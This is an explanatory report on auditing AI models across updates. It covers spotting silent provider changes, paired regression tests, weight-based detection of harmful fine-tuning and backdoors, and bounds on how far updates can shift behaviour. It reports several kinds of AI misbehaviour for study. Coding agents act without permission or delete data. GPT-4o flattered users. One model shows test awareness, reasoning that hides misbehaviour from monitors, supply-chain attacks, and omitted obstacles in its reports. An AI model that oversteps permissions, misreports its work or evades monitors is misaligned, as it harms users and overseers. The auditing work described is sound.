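| Company | Stated minimum | What happened to a model in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large 2411 |
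| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1 is still available |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks, or 3 days for a redirect | DeepSeek-V3.1 left the service used in the study in May 2026 |
| Google | None for stable versions | About 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |

None of the contracts guaranteed a stable model. Even Anthropic's 60-day commitment appears only in its documentation, which the company can edit. One person classified the documents with help from a language model. Large customers may also negotiate better terms.

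New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year. Facchini instead proposes repeating audits after specific events, such as a model's retirement notice, a redirect or a change in the server's identifying code. Providers would have to announce these events and identify the model version in every response. This rule is better than a yearly one for product drift, which usually happens on a known date. Version drift often happens without an announcement, so customers would still need regular checks and a deadline for the next audit.

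Facchini's other proposal is to audit a property across a provider's successive models. This makes sense for a bias that all of them share, but it would work less well for the coding agent. OpenAI's Astra models became more likely to proceed without permission from one version to the next, so an auditor could not assume that a good result for one version would hold for the next.

### Checking that the served model is the audited one

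If the auditor can examine the company's files, they can fairly easily check whether the released files are the ones they audited. A **hash** is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one number in the file will almost certainly change the code. The auditor can record hashes for checkpoint 40, the system prompt and the tools, and compare them with hashes of the files in the released product. Matching hashes show that the files are the same, but the auditor also needs deployment records to confirm that the servers load them. A mismatch does not show how serious a change is, because even correcting a comma in the prompt changes its hash.

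Customers usually cannot see the weights, but they can request a fixed version instead of a general name that the provider may redirect to another version. For every request, they should log the version requested, the model name the service returned, any server fingerprint, the settings and a hash of the prompt. Facchini could rule out the prompts as the cause of GPT-4.1's change only because the study's records included the exact text from both years.

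The returned model name is only the provider's claim about which model responded. Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite universities rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in five weeks while the returned name stayed the same. Facchini repeated the test only once per model, so the rise could be a real change or unusually large random variation.

Customers can also test the outputs. On the day of the audit, the auditor sends the coding agent 100 prompts, 20 times each, and saves the answers. Later, the customer sends the same prompts another 20 times each. Even an unchanged model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the customer calculates the average difference between the old and new answers. The customer then randomly splits the 40 answers to each prompt into two groups of 20 and recalculates the average difference, repeating this thousands of times. If the original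 difference is larger than 99% of the differences from the random splits, the service has probably changed.

The most useful prompts are ones where the agent sometimes asks for permission and sometimes doesn't, because a small change in the model can change how often it asks. The customer should mix these prompts with ordinary requests, so that a dishonest provider can't recognise the test prompts and send only those to the audited model. A weekly test at this threshold will give a false alarm about once every two years, so the customer should repeat a failed test before paying for a new audit.

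Even a long series of passed tests cannot rule out that the model has been replaced with one that behaves differently only on a rare trigger input. Customers therefore also need the provider's record of changes, and they will probably have to negotiate for it, since the standard contracts do not require providers to give advance notice of changes to a particular model.

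## Comparing the new version with the old

Once the coding company knows that its agent has changed, it has to find out whether anything got worse. A **regression** is a property that is worse in the new version than in the old one. Testing only the new version is often a poor way to find regressions, because scores also depend on how hard the tasks are, how strict the graders are and whether the agent recognises the test. Comparing both versions on the same test cancels out some of the error from these sources.

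### Giving both versions the same test

In a **paired test**, both versions get the same tasks, tools, permissions and time limits, start from identical copies of each repository, and are scored by the same graders. The company should run the old version again instead of reusing its old score. OpenAI warns that scores in its earlier system cards generally can't be compared with newer ones, because its policies, graders and datasets change.

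Both versions should be tested with the settings customers use, because settings can change the size of the difference between them. In OpenAI's adversarial workplace tests, GPT-5.6 Sol caused harm such as data leaks or unauthorised purchases in 18.8% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 3.4%. When the models also received the confirmation policy that users get by default, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%, so the gap shrank from about 15 percentage points to 5. Neither model took a destructive action with the policy in place, so the test could not show which was less likely to do so.

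The agent may also behave differently each time it attempts the same task. In the earlier database experiment, it wiped the database in 9 of 200 runs, so one run per version would probably show no difference even if the new version wiped it five times as often. Repeated runs show which tasks the agent now does worse, but they don't replace testing on a variety of tasks.

### How many runs a comparison needs

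Suppose an update doubles the rate of unauthorised destructive actions from 0.1% to 0.2%. The company wants an 80% chance of detecting this (80% power), and at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference between two equally good versions (5% significance). If it gives each version its own random tasks, the number of runs per version is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

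where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. The answer is about 23,500 runs per version, in which the company should expect about 24 failures from the old version and 47 from the new one.

The first safety claim needed only 3,000 clean runs because it compared one version with a fixed limit. When two versions are compared, both failure rates are uncertain. With 3,000 runs of each, the company should expect about 3 failures from the old version and 6 from the new one. But if both versions were equally likely to fail, the new one would still have six or more of the nine failures 25% of the time.

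Pairing can reduce the number of runs if both versions tend to fail on the same tasks, because only the tasks on which they differ count towards the comparison:

| What the company wants to detect | Runs per version |
|---|---|
| A rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, unpaired | 23,500 |
| The same rise, paired, if half of the old version's failures recur | 15,700 |
| The same rise, paired, if all of them recur | 7,800 |
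| A rise from 4.5% to 9% in one risky situation, unpaired | 480 |

Pairing would probably save much less for the coding agent than the middle rows suggest. If all the agent's failures came from situations in which the old version fails 4.5% of the time and the new one 9%, only 9% of the old version's failures would recur, and pairing would save about 6% of the runs. The last row is more useful because it shows that the company can detect a doubling of the failure rate in a known risky situation with a few hundred runs, though it learns nothing about other situations. The company should therefore run these targeted comparisons after every update and reserve the large comparison for major changes.

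### OpenAI's comparison on 54,218 tasks

OpenAI has run a paired test large enough to detect rates this low. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each continued 54,218 past coding tasks from OpenAI staff, starting from the same point in each task, while another model simulated the tools. An automated monitor flagged serious misconduct, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. It flagged Sol on 73 tasks (0.135%) and Astra on 34 (0.063%). A difference this large would arise by chance only about 2 times in 10,000.

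Besides chance, awareness of being tested could explain the difference. On 9.6% of the tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed such awareness, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI looked only at tasks where neither model's written reasoning showed it, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This is reassuring, but the check cannot detect awareness that doesn't appear in a model's written reasoning.

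Using the same monitor for both versions is also fair only if it catches the same share of misconduct in each, and it may not have done so here. It judged misconduct from the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found in separate tests that Astra's reasoning was less likely to reveal misbehaviour. Suppose the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious misconduct but only 60% of Astra's. The true numbers would then be about 91 and 57, a drop of 38% instead of the measured 53%.

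A better total can also hide worse results in one category. Astra had fewer flags overall but more for searching for credentials. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in simulated cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra carried out a supply-chain attack, which targets software that other programs rely on, in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which was given fewer tests.

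OpenAI's system card reports that Astra behaved maliciously in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Because the wording of a task can affect results this much, the company should compare versions separately on each hazard in its safety case, using more than one wording.

### How small losses add up

No test of practical size can rule out every tiny increase in the failure rate, so the company has to decide how large an increase it will accept. Suppose it approves any update that raises the rate by no more than 0.1 percentage points over the previous version. If every update raises it by that much, the first takes the rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, and the tenth takes it to 1.1%. Every update has passed its test, but the agent now takes 11,000 destructive actions per million tasks, 11 times as many as the safety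 claim allows.

The EU's code of practice seems to allow a chain of reference models, which could have the same problem. The solution is to compare every new version with a fixed baseline (checkpoint 40 in the example) and apply the allowance to the total change since then. The second update would then fail.

A fixed baseline also makes gradual decline much easier to detect. Detecting the rise from 1.0% to 1.1% caused by the tenth update would take about 163,000 runs per version, while detecting the full rise from 0.1% to 1.1% would take about 1,000. The company should still test each version against the limit of 1 in 1,000, because a version can be no worse than its baseline and still exceed that limit.

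To keep the baseline usable, the company has to save the weights, prompt, tools and graders in working order. Customers who use a provider's model often can't do this, because the provider may retire the old version. When the company replaces checkpoint 40 as its baseline, it should carry over only what is left of the allowance, or the losses can start adding up again.

### Checking the results early

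A test with 23,500 runs per version takes time, and the team will want to look at the results before it ends. Suppose they look ten times, at equal intervals, and stop as soon as the difference is significant at the usual 5% level. If the versions are equally good, the chance of a false alarm is about 19%. The team could instead require significance at the 0.5% level at each of the ten looks, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below 5%, but they would have to fix the number of looks in advance.

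Other methods remain valid however often someone checks the results. One works like a series of bets. The company starts with a score of 1 and ignores every task on which both versions succeed or both fail. It multiplies the score by 4/3 when only the new version fails and by 2/3 when only the old version fails. If the versions are equally good, these two outcomes are equally likely, so the score stays at 1 on average and has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The company can therefore check after every task and raise the alarm if the score reaches 20.

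For example, if only the new version fails on 21 tasks and only the old one fails on 7, the score is about 25 and the company should stop the update. If the new version's true failure rate is 0.2% and the old one's is 0.1%, the alarm comes after an average of about 18,000 tasks per version. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) cites a method by Chugg and colleagues that controls false alarms across repeated inspections in fairness audits.

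A score below 20 does not show that the new version is as good as the old one, because the company may have too few failures to tell. This method also does not stop a team from trying again after a rejection. If a test catches a bad update 80% of the time and the team submits five slightly different bad versions, there is a 67% chance that at least one passes. The company should record every rejected version and require stronger evidence after each rejection.

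### When a clearer result is less reliable

In a study published in September 2026, Ceross and Zhu examined audits of models that developers retrain over time. The audits assess whether retraining widened or narrowed the gap between two groups in how often the model makes correct or mistaken predictions. The researchers compared each updated model with the unchanged original on the same people, over ten periods. Because they simulated the data, they knew the true change and could check the audits' conclusions against it.

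An audit could conclude that the gap had shrunk, grown or changed by no more than 0.5 percentage points, or it could reach no conclusion. The result depended on a 95% interval, a range that should contain the true change in 95% of audits. The researchers calculated the intervals by repeatedly resampling the audit data. The percentile method takes the middle 95% of the resampled results, and the basic method flips that range around the original estimate. For example, if the estimate is −2 and the percentile interval runs from −3 to 0.5, the basic interval runs from −4.5 to −1. The two intervals are equally wide, but the audit reaches no conclusion with the first and concludes that the gap has shrunk with the second.

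In one setting, Ceross and Zhu ran 2,000 audits with 1,250 people per period:

| Method | Intervals containing the true change | Correct conclusions | Wrong conclusions | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 92.20% | 78 | 3 | 1,919 |
| Basic | 84.55% | 376 | 43 | 1,581 |
| Basic, with smaller resamples | 78.55% | 508 | 64 | 1,428 |

When the percentile method reached a conclusion, it was wrong 3.7% of the time, compared with 10.3% for the basic method and 11.2% for the version with smaller resamples. An auditor who chooses the methods in the lower rows for their clearer answers therefore risks more errors. Thirteen of the basic method's 43 errors were false claims that the gap had shrunk, which could discourage a company from investigating further. The percentile method isn't always better, since its intervals contained the true change less often than the basic method's in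 19 of 64 simpler simulations, though more often in 41.

One source of error is random noise, which makes small gaps look larger. Suppose the original model treats both groups identically and the updated model has a true gap of 5 points. With 500 people in one group and 2,000 in the other, chance gives the original model an apparent gap of about 2 points on average, while the updated model's gap is almost unaffected. The audit therefore finds an average increase of only about 3 points. Averaging over ten periods narrows the interval around this estimate but does not correct the error.

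The coding company would have a similar problem if it compared versions by their worst failure rate among 20 types of task, because the worst of many noisy results tends to be too high. An overall failure rate does not have this bias, but it depends on the mix of tasks.

In Ceross and Zhu's example using US census data, the effect of updating on the gap in false positives between Black and White people depended on how the records were weighted. The gap shrank by 0.69 points when every record counted equally, but grew by 0.53 points when records were weighted by the number of people each represents. Black people's false-positive rate rose in both cases, so even the smaller gap was no improvement for them. Ceross and Zhu want auditors to decide how much change is acceptable before they see the results, and to report each group's rates as well as the gap.

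### Comparing the networks directly

An auditor with white-box access can also compare the two versions' weights and internal activity. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones shows which parts of the network changed and by how much. Running both versions on the same tasks and comparing their internal activity shows which tasks they process differently. If activity has changed most on tasks involving backups, the auditor could examine those first. But the auditor can't judge risk by the size of a change alone, because a large change may be harmless and a small one may be enough to stop the agent from asking permission.

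In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (October 2026), Bao, Zhang and colleagues tried to identify harmful training from a model's weights, without running the model or seeing its training data. They first trained reference models from a trusted base model, some to comply with harmful requests, some to refuse them, and some to do ordinary tasks such as mathematics and coding. They then calculated how much an unknown model's change in weights resembled the harmful references and how much it resembled the harmless ones. The score is the harmful pattern's share of the best fit, so a fit that uses 0.3 of the harmful pattern and 0.9 of the harmless one scores 0.3/1.2, or 0.25. The score measures resemblance, not the share of harmful training data.

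The test of the score covered 760 checkpoints of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, with the share of harmful examples varying from 0% to 100%. For each model, the score put the checkpoints in almost exactly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.986 to 0.992.

To test whether the score just detects exposure to harmful requests, the researchers trained matched pairs of models on the same requests in the same order, with answers that complied in one case and refused in the other. The score rose with the share of harmful requests only for the models that learned to comply. It also followed the share of harmful examples more closely than their number. The score is far more informative than the size of the change in weights. Across four kinds of test, a harmful checkpoint scored higher than a harmless one 91% to 100% of the time, compared with 64% to 74% using only the size of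 the change.

Checkpoints with higher scores were also easier to trick into giving harmful answers, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.93. This is good evidence that the score measures something relevant to safety, but where the correlation was weaker, there could be many exceptions.

The auditor needs the original base model and a set of reference models trained from it. Four references of each kind were enough for two of the models, but the other two needed eight, so an auditor would have to train 12 to 24 models for each new base model. Fewer references still preserved much of the order but gave less stable scores.

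The method also performs poorly on kinds of harm that its reference models do not cover. For backdoors that produced toxic answers only after a trigger phrase, it ranked harmful checkpoints above harmless ones 23% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Adding backdoored reference models raised this to 72%, with large differences between base models. The researchers tested only supervised fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether the method would work on an agent changed through reinforcement learning.

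For the bank's copy of the coding agent, the method could help an outside auditor check whether someone had trained it on destructive examples. It would probably be less useful for the more likely problem, in which training on thousands of harmless edits makes the agent less likely to ask before deleting something. The change in weights would then look like the result of harmless training, so the auditor would still have to run both versions on tasks that involve deletions.

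### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By 27 April, OpenAI had seen that something was wrong and had changed the system prompt to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

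OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update's standard evaluations generally looked good and that the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results from users and launched it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, although OpenAI had discussed the risk and was researching related problems.

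A larger trial would probably not have helped. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training reward, and the trial also relied partly on such ratings. If people tend to rate flattery highly, a model that learns to flatter them will do well in both training and the trial. The company needed a measure that did not depend on whether users were pleased, such as how often the model endorsed a bad plan.

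Besides the new reward, the update included changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI had also tested each change separately, and each had looked beneficial. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A company that approves changes one at a time therefore also has to compare the combined version with the old one, on every hazard as well as on general quality.

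After the withdrawal, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to treating problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the user trials look good.

### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision of September 2026

OpenAI found the regressions in GPT-6.1 Astra before release. It withheld the model, planned for October, because internal tests showed that the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra and less careful to ask permission. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes, the model also sometimes turned to outside tools when this might be unsafe. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

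The model had also improved. It was less likely to stop before finishing a task, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, and Jain acknowledged that it is hard to make an agent push through obstacles while staying within its permitted scope. If OpenAI had compared the versions only by how many tasks they completed, the new one might have looked better because of the persistence that made it less safe. The coding company could easily make this mistake, since an agent that never stops to ask will finish more jobs.

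OpenAI was better able to notice the problem than it had been with GPT-4o, because the fixed tests it now repeats on each new model include ones for misleading users and exceeding permissions. It also acted on the results. However, press reports of the decision do not include failure rates, so outsiders cannot tell how large the regressions were or whether a slightly smaller one would have passed. OpenAI said it would investigate the cause and hoped to train later models from the same base.

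GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But according to the parts of its system card that Mowshowitz quotes, it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI therefore released a model that was somewhat worse at one aspect of honesty, which was one of the areas that had stopped GPT-6.1. If the next version is slightly worse again, comparing it only with GPT-6.2 will understate the decline in honesty since GPT-6 Astra.

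## Guarantees that cover future updates

If the coding company releases a new checkpoint every five hours, as Cursor sometimes does, it will release more than 400 in the three months its safety claim covers. It can't fully audit each one, so it would like a single audit to cover future versions too. A test of the current weights can do this only if something restricts what later weights may be. Theorists have studied several such restrictions, mostly for systems much simpler than a language model.

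### Promising to keep certain answers

*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) considers an auditor who checks a lender's model for **demographic parity**, meaning that it approves the same share of applicants from two groups. The auditor knows which family of models the lender's model belongs to, sends it applicants and records its decisions. Afterwards, the lender may switch to any other model in the family that gives the same decisions on those applicants. The audit is **manipulation-proof** to within ε if the gap between the two groups' approval rates stays within ε of the auditor's estimate whichever of these models the lender chooses.

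Random sampling does not achieve this. Suppose one group has 2,000 applicants, the model rejects everyone in both groups, and the auditor checks 1,000 of the 2,000. The auditor correctly reports a gap of zero in approval rates. If the family of models is flexible enough, the lender can switch to one that approves the other 1,000, which raises the gap to 50 percentage points without contradicting any recorded answer. An update can do this even if the lender does not intend to deceive anyone. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) mentions a 2020 study of polarisation on Facebook during which the algorithm changed without notice.

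The auditor can do better by choosing informative applicants. If the model is a straight-line rule based on income and age, a few applicants close to the line reveal almost exactly where it runs. The auditor has then nearly reconstructed the model, so any other model that gives the same answers for those applicants is nearly identical. Ajarra and Basu (2026) object in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* that this leaves the owner almost no room for real updates.

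With flexible models, the auditor has to hold a large share of all the answers fixed. *Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026) proves that the owner can always widen the gap by at least (N − B)/s, where N is the number of decisions the owner could reverse to widen the gap, B is the number of people the auditor checks, and s is the size of the larger group. With 1,000 people in each group and half of each approved, N is 1,000. Even if the auditor picks the best 400 people to check, the owner can still create a gap of 60 points, and limiting the gap to 1 point requires checking 990 people. These figures assume the owner can build any model. In experiments with logistic regression and neural networks, owners could not widen the gap as much, but larger audits still did not stop them completely.

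For the coding agent, such a guarantee would require every new checkpoint to behave as before on the 3,000 audited tasks. That is a useful regression test, but a network with billions of weights could pass it and still behave differently on almost any other task.

### Listing the allowed updates

Ajarra and Basu instead have the owner tell the auditor which models it may switch to. The audit works like this:

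1. The owner provides the current model's decisions on a random sample of people. The auditor does not need to know what kind of model made them.
2. The owner describes the class of allowed updates, such as all random forests (collections of decision trees) of a certain size.
3. The auditor estimates the current gap between the groups from the sample.
4. The auditor searches the class for models with the same gap, within a tolerance ε. These models form the **prospect class**.

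The owner could then switch to any model in the prospect class without another fairness audit. In **weak auditing**, the auditor only has to find one such model. In **strong auditing**, the auditor has to find all of them and exclude any model that changes the gap.

If the owner lists a finite number |F| of candidates, weak auditing takes about (18/ε²) · ln(8|F|/δ) samples, up to a constant factor, where ε is the tolerance and δ is the chance that the audit goes wrong. With 1,000 candidates and ε and δ both 0.05, that is about 86,000 samples. A million candidates would take only about 136,000. Reducing the tolerance increases the number much more. With 1,000 candidates and the same δ, a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points, the scale of the coding company's claim, would take about 216 million samples.

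Many classes contain infinitely many models, so theorists count how many different ways a class can label a given set of people. The **VC dimension** is the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible yes-or-no combination. For straight lines in a plane it is 3, because lines can divide any three points that are not in a row in all eight ways, but cannot divide any four points in all sixteen.

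An auditor measuring parity can ignore some of these differences. Suppose two of the three people belong to one group and the third to the other. Approving just one of the pair gives the same gap whichever one it is, and approving everyone gives the same gap as approving no one. The eight combinations produce only five gaps: −100, −50, 0, 50 and 100 points. Ajarra and Basu's **SP dimension** (for statistical parity, or demographic parity) is the base-2 logarithm of this count, so here it is about 2.3 instead of 3. The number of samples needed for weak auditing grows roughly in proportion to the SP dimension divided by ε².

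Auditing parity is therefore only slightly easier than learning the model. By Ajarra and Basu's formula, the SP dimension is at most 1 below the VC dimension if the points include both groups. If the VC dimension is infinite, so is the SP dimension, and no sample is large enough. For any sample of people, the class contains models that agree on everyone in the sample and differ on everyone else. The paper's proof uses a stricter bound, which the paper's own three-person example violates, but the conclusion still follows from the formula. The auditor can still measure any one finished model with an ordinary random sample, but can't vouch for the whole class in advance.

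Ajarra and Basu tested the method on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, and on a dataset of student performance. The original model was a logistic regression, and the owner wanted to replace it with either a small neural network or a random forest. Because both classes are infinite, the researchers drew a limited number of candidates from each. With 1,000 labelled samples, they estimated the share of candidates that preserved the gap to within half a percentage point.

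Their estimates of the gap itself were less accurate. They were off by 2.3 points on COMPAS and 0.8 on the student data. Both errors exceed the stated tolerance of 0.5, although the paper describes them as within it. In two of the tests, only 7.5% and 12.5% of the candidates preserved the gap, so an owner who picked an allowed update without checking it would probably have changed the model's fairness.

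### From lending decisions to a coding agent

Ajarra and Basu consider their framework promising for language models but leave that application to future work. The claim about the coding agent is very different from demographic parity, which is an average over yes-or-no decisions, where mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out. The claim about the agent concerns a rare event in a long series of actions, and a careful deletion for one customer doesn't make up for a careless one elsewhere.

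The auditor must also be able to search the class of updates. A lender can hand over 1,000 finished random forests, but the coding company can't list all the networks that another month of reinforcement learning might produce. Any real network has a finite number of weights and so a finite VC dimension, but this helps very little, because if the SP dimension were a billion, a tolerance of 5 points would take on the order of 400 billion samples. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) concludes that the owner of a large-capacity model can always game a black-box audit without losing much accuracy. It recommends giving regulators more access or exploring certificate-based audits.

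A list can still help with small changes. If the company expects to choose among 50 versions of the system prompt, it could write all 50 now and have the auditor test each with checkpoint 40. About 6,900 clean tasks per prompt would give 95% confidence that all 50 meet the limit of 1 in 1,000. The company could then switch between them freely, as long as the weights and tools stayed the same.

### Limiting how far an update moves the model

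Another approach is to require every new version to stay close to the audited one, for example by limiting the distance between their weights. This doesn't help if the audited version is unsafe, because a model that stays close to it remains unsafe. If moving the weights by a distance d can change the failure rate by at most L × d, the company can calculate the worst possible increase. Latif and colleagues derive a bound of this type for their method of restoring safety, but they never estimated L, which could be large, and they do not consider the bound a safety certificate.

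The effect of an update on safety depends on the direction in which the weights move as well as the distance. *AsFT* (2025) defines a "safety basin" as a region around a model's weights in which changes in random directions keep its rate of harmful answers below some threshold, but fine-tuning does not move weights at random. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) found that moving the weights in directions associated with safe or dangerous behaviour changed safety predictably, though in one model this held only for about the first 60% of the movement tested.

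A company can instead measure how far the outputs move. **KL divergence** measures how differently two versions distribute probability over possible outputs, and is 0 if they are identical. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event, such as a destructive action, can change by at most √(KL/2). *TMS* (2026) uses this to bound how much fine-tuning can change a model's scores on other tasks, and *MMLA* (2026) adds up the bounds over a series of updates. For the coding agent, the largest possible increase in the failure rate would be:

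| KL divergence of each update | After 1 update | After 10 updates | After 100 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.1 points | 71 points | No useful limit |
| 0.0001 | 0.7 points | 7.1 points | 71 points |
| 0.000002 | 0.1 points | 1 point | 10 points |

The company's total allowance is 0.1 points. A single update with a divergence of 0.01 could exceed it by a factor of 70, and after 15 such updates the bound allows any failure rate. Divergence also adds up over the tokens in a task. To keep the total at 0.000002 over 5,000 tokens, the average per token would have to be below one part in 2 billion, which leaves practically no room for training.

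Knowing roughly how often the old version fails can tighten the bound. Pinsker's inequality has to hold for every possible starting rate, but the company has evidence that the old version fails on at most 0.1% of tasks. Given that rate, an update with a divergence of 0.01 can raise the failure rate to at most about 0.8%, compared with 7.2% under Pinsker's inequality. The tighter bound is still eight times the limit.

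The bound also improves if the company knows which inputs the update affected. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) has developers declare which inputs an update should affect, then measures the divergence on all the others. A model's preferred answer to an input can change only if the divergence on that input is at least g²/2, where g is the old version's margin for its preferred answer. If the agent preferred asking permission to deleting by 60% to 40%, g is 0.2 and a divergence of 0.02 could be enough to reverse the preference. At 95% to 5%, a reversal would require a divergence of at least about 0.4.

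In the tests, this bound was within a factor of 4.6 of the number of decisions that changed unintentionally. Average divergence was less informative, because updates with similar averages, between 0.01 and 0.03, changed from 1.4% to 5.2% of the decisions they were meant to leave alone. The bound provably holds on the inputs measured, but it may be looser for other models, and it doesn't cover a trigger input that nobody has measured.

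Developers can also restrict which weights may change. *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (2026) calculates how many weights in a small model's output layer can change together without risk exceeding a fixed limit. Such a guarantee could cover a minor correction, but not another month of reinforcement learning on the whole network.

A model may still be safe when its bound is loose. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) tested models that replace costly experiments in design work, changing the mix of designs they had to assess. The worst-case bound became useless at the smallest change tested, a shift of about 3%, but the measured error didn't exceed its permitted level until the shift reached about 20%. The paper recommends treating approval as void after a shift and earning it again, since renewal takes few resources. The coding company could likewise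 treat divergence as a trigger for a new audit instead of a guarantee.

### When an old version's record counts

Distance bounds don't take into account the old version's record in use. Safety engineers have studied how to use such records, mainly for self-driving vehicles, whose software also changes often. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) starts with a limited claim, that the system will not fail during a certain amount of future use. If a developer is 90% sure that the system has no relevant fault, and it has completed 100,000 tasks without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that it will complete the next 300,000 without one.

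The calculation uses conservative Bayesian inference, in which the developer states only the beliefs it can defend and the method assumes the worst about everything else. It shows how quickly a company can expand a cautious release. Six months without a failure support confidence in the next 18 months if use stays constant, but only in the next six if use grows steadily from zero. A single failure invalidates the argument, so the method would suit the coding agent's confirmation program, which could plausibly contain no faults, much better than the agent itself.

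The calculation also assumes that the failure rate stays the same, so it normally stops being valid after an upgrade. Bishop and colleagues suggest that if a developer can convincingly show that an upgrade does not reduce safety, it can apply the old version's record to the new one, and any error will only make the new version look less safe than it is.

This works before anyone tests the new version, but it can fail afterwards, as Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) show in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*. Suppose the company thinks there is an even chance that the old agent never fails and an even chance that it has a fault that makes it fail on 10% of tasks. If the fault exists, the upgrade cuts that rate to 1%, so the new agent is certainly no worse. It then completes 100 tasks without failing. If the company reuses its old beliefs, it will conclude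 that the agent almost certainly never fails, because an agent with a 10% failure rate would have only a 1 in 38,000 chance of passing. But the upgrade also made the fault harder to detect. An agent with a 1% failure rate passes 37% of the time, so there is still a 27% chance that the new agent has the fault.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, combine the two kinds of evidence more carefully. They require "unconditional improvement", which means that the developer has the same confidence, φ, that the new version is no worse, whatever the old version's true failure rate was. Suppose the required limit is p, and the developer also has some prior confidence that each version's failure rate is below a much lower rate, ε. As the old version's clean record grows without limit, the lowest justified confidence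 that the new version meets the limit, after n clean tasks of its own, approaches

φ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

For the coding agent, with p at 1 in 1,000 and ε at 1 in 10,000, this gives:

| Confidence that the update did no harm (φ) | Confidence with no new tests | After 1,000 clean tasks | Clean tasks needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 71% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 80% | 91% | 1,731 |
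| 90% | 90% | 96% | 830 |
| 95% | 95% | 98% | 0 |

A clean record for the old version, however long, cannot raise confidence in an untested update above φ, the confidence that the update did no harm. The guarantee therefore depends on how the company estimates φ. It could look at its past updates. If 18 of the last 20 were no worse than their predecessors, 90% might be reasonable for a similar update, though 20 cases are few and some regressions may have gone unnoticed.

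The condition also excludes many AI updates. Adding an independent safety monitor fits the condition, because the new system should then fail only where the old one did. But retraining an agent to finish more tasks may not meet it, because better performance can come with worse safety, as it did in GPT-6.1 Astra.

A longer clean record for the old version can even reduce confidence in the new one if the developer assumes only that systems built with the new method are usually better than those built with the old method. An exceptionally long clean record suggests that this particular old system was unusually good, so its replacement may well be worse. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues discuss an example from earlier work in which confidence began to fall after about 500 million clean trips or similar demands.

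Even when old evidence counts, it may be worth much less than new evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a vehicle that has driven in winter and will now drive in summer. In its example, which assumes 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. The vehicle's software stays the same, and the paper leaves software updates to future work.

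### Models that learn during use

In **continual learning**, a model's weights keep changing while it serves users, so there is no fixed new version to compare with the old one. In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models and was probably still some way off. Cursor's Composer comes close, but the company still tests each checkpoint before releasing it. Other agents keep their weights fixed and store what they learn as notes or new tools, which can also change their behaviour.

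*A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports early evidence that safety declined whether agents changed their weights, memory, tools or working methods. SEAgent, a computer-using agent, completed unsafe tasks 39.5% of the time before it modified itself and 55.3% afterwards. Even experience with only harmless tasks could make agents more vulnerable to attacks on later, riskier tasks.

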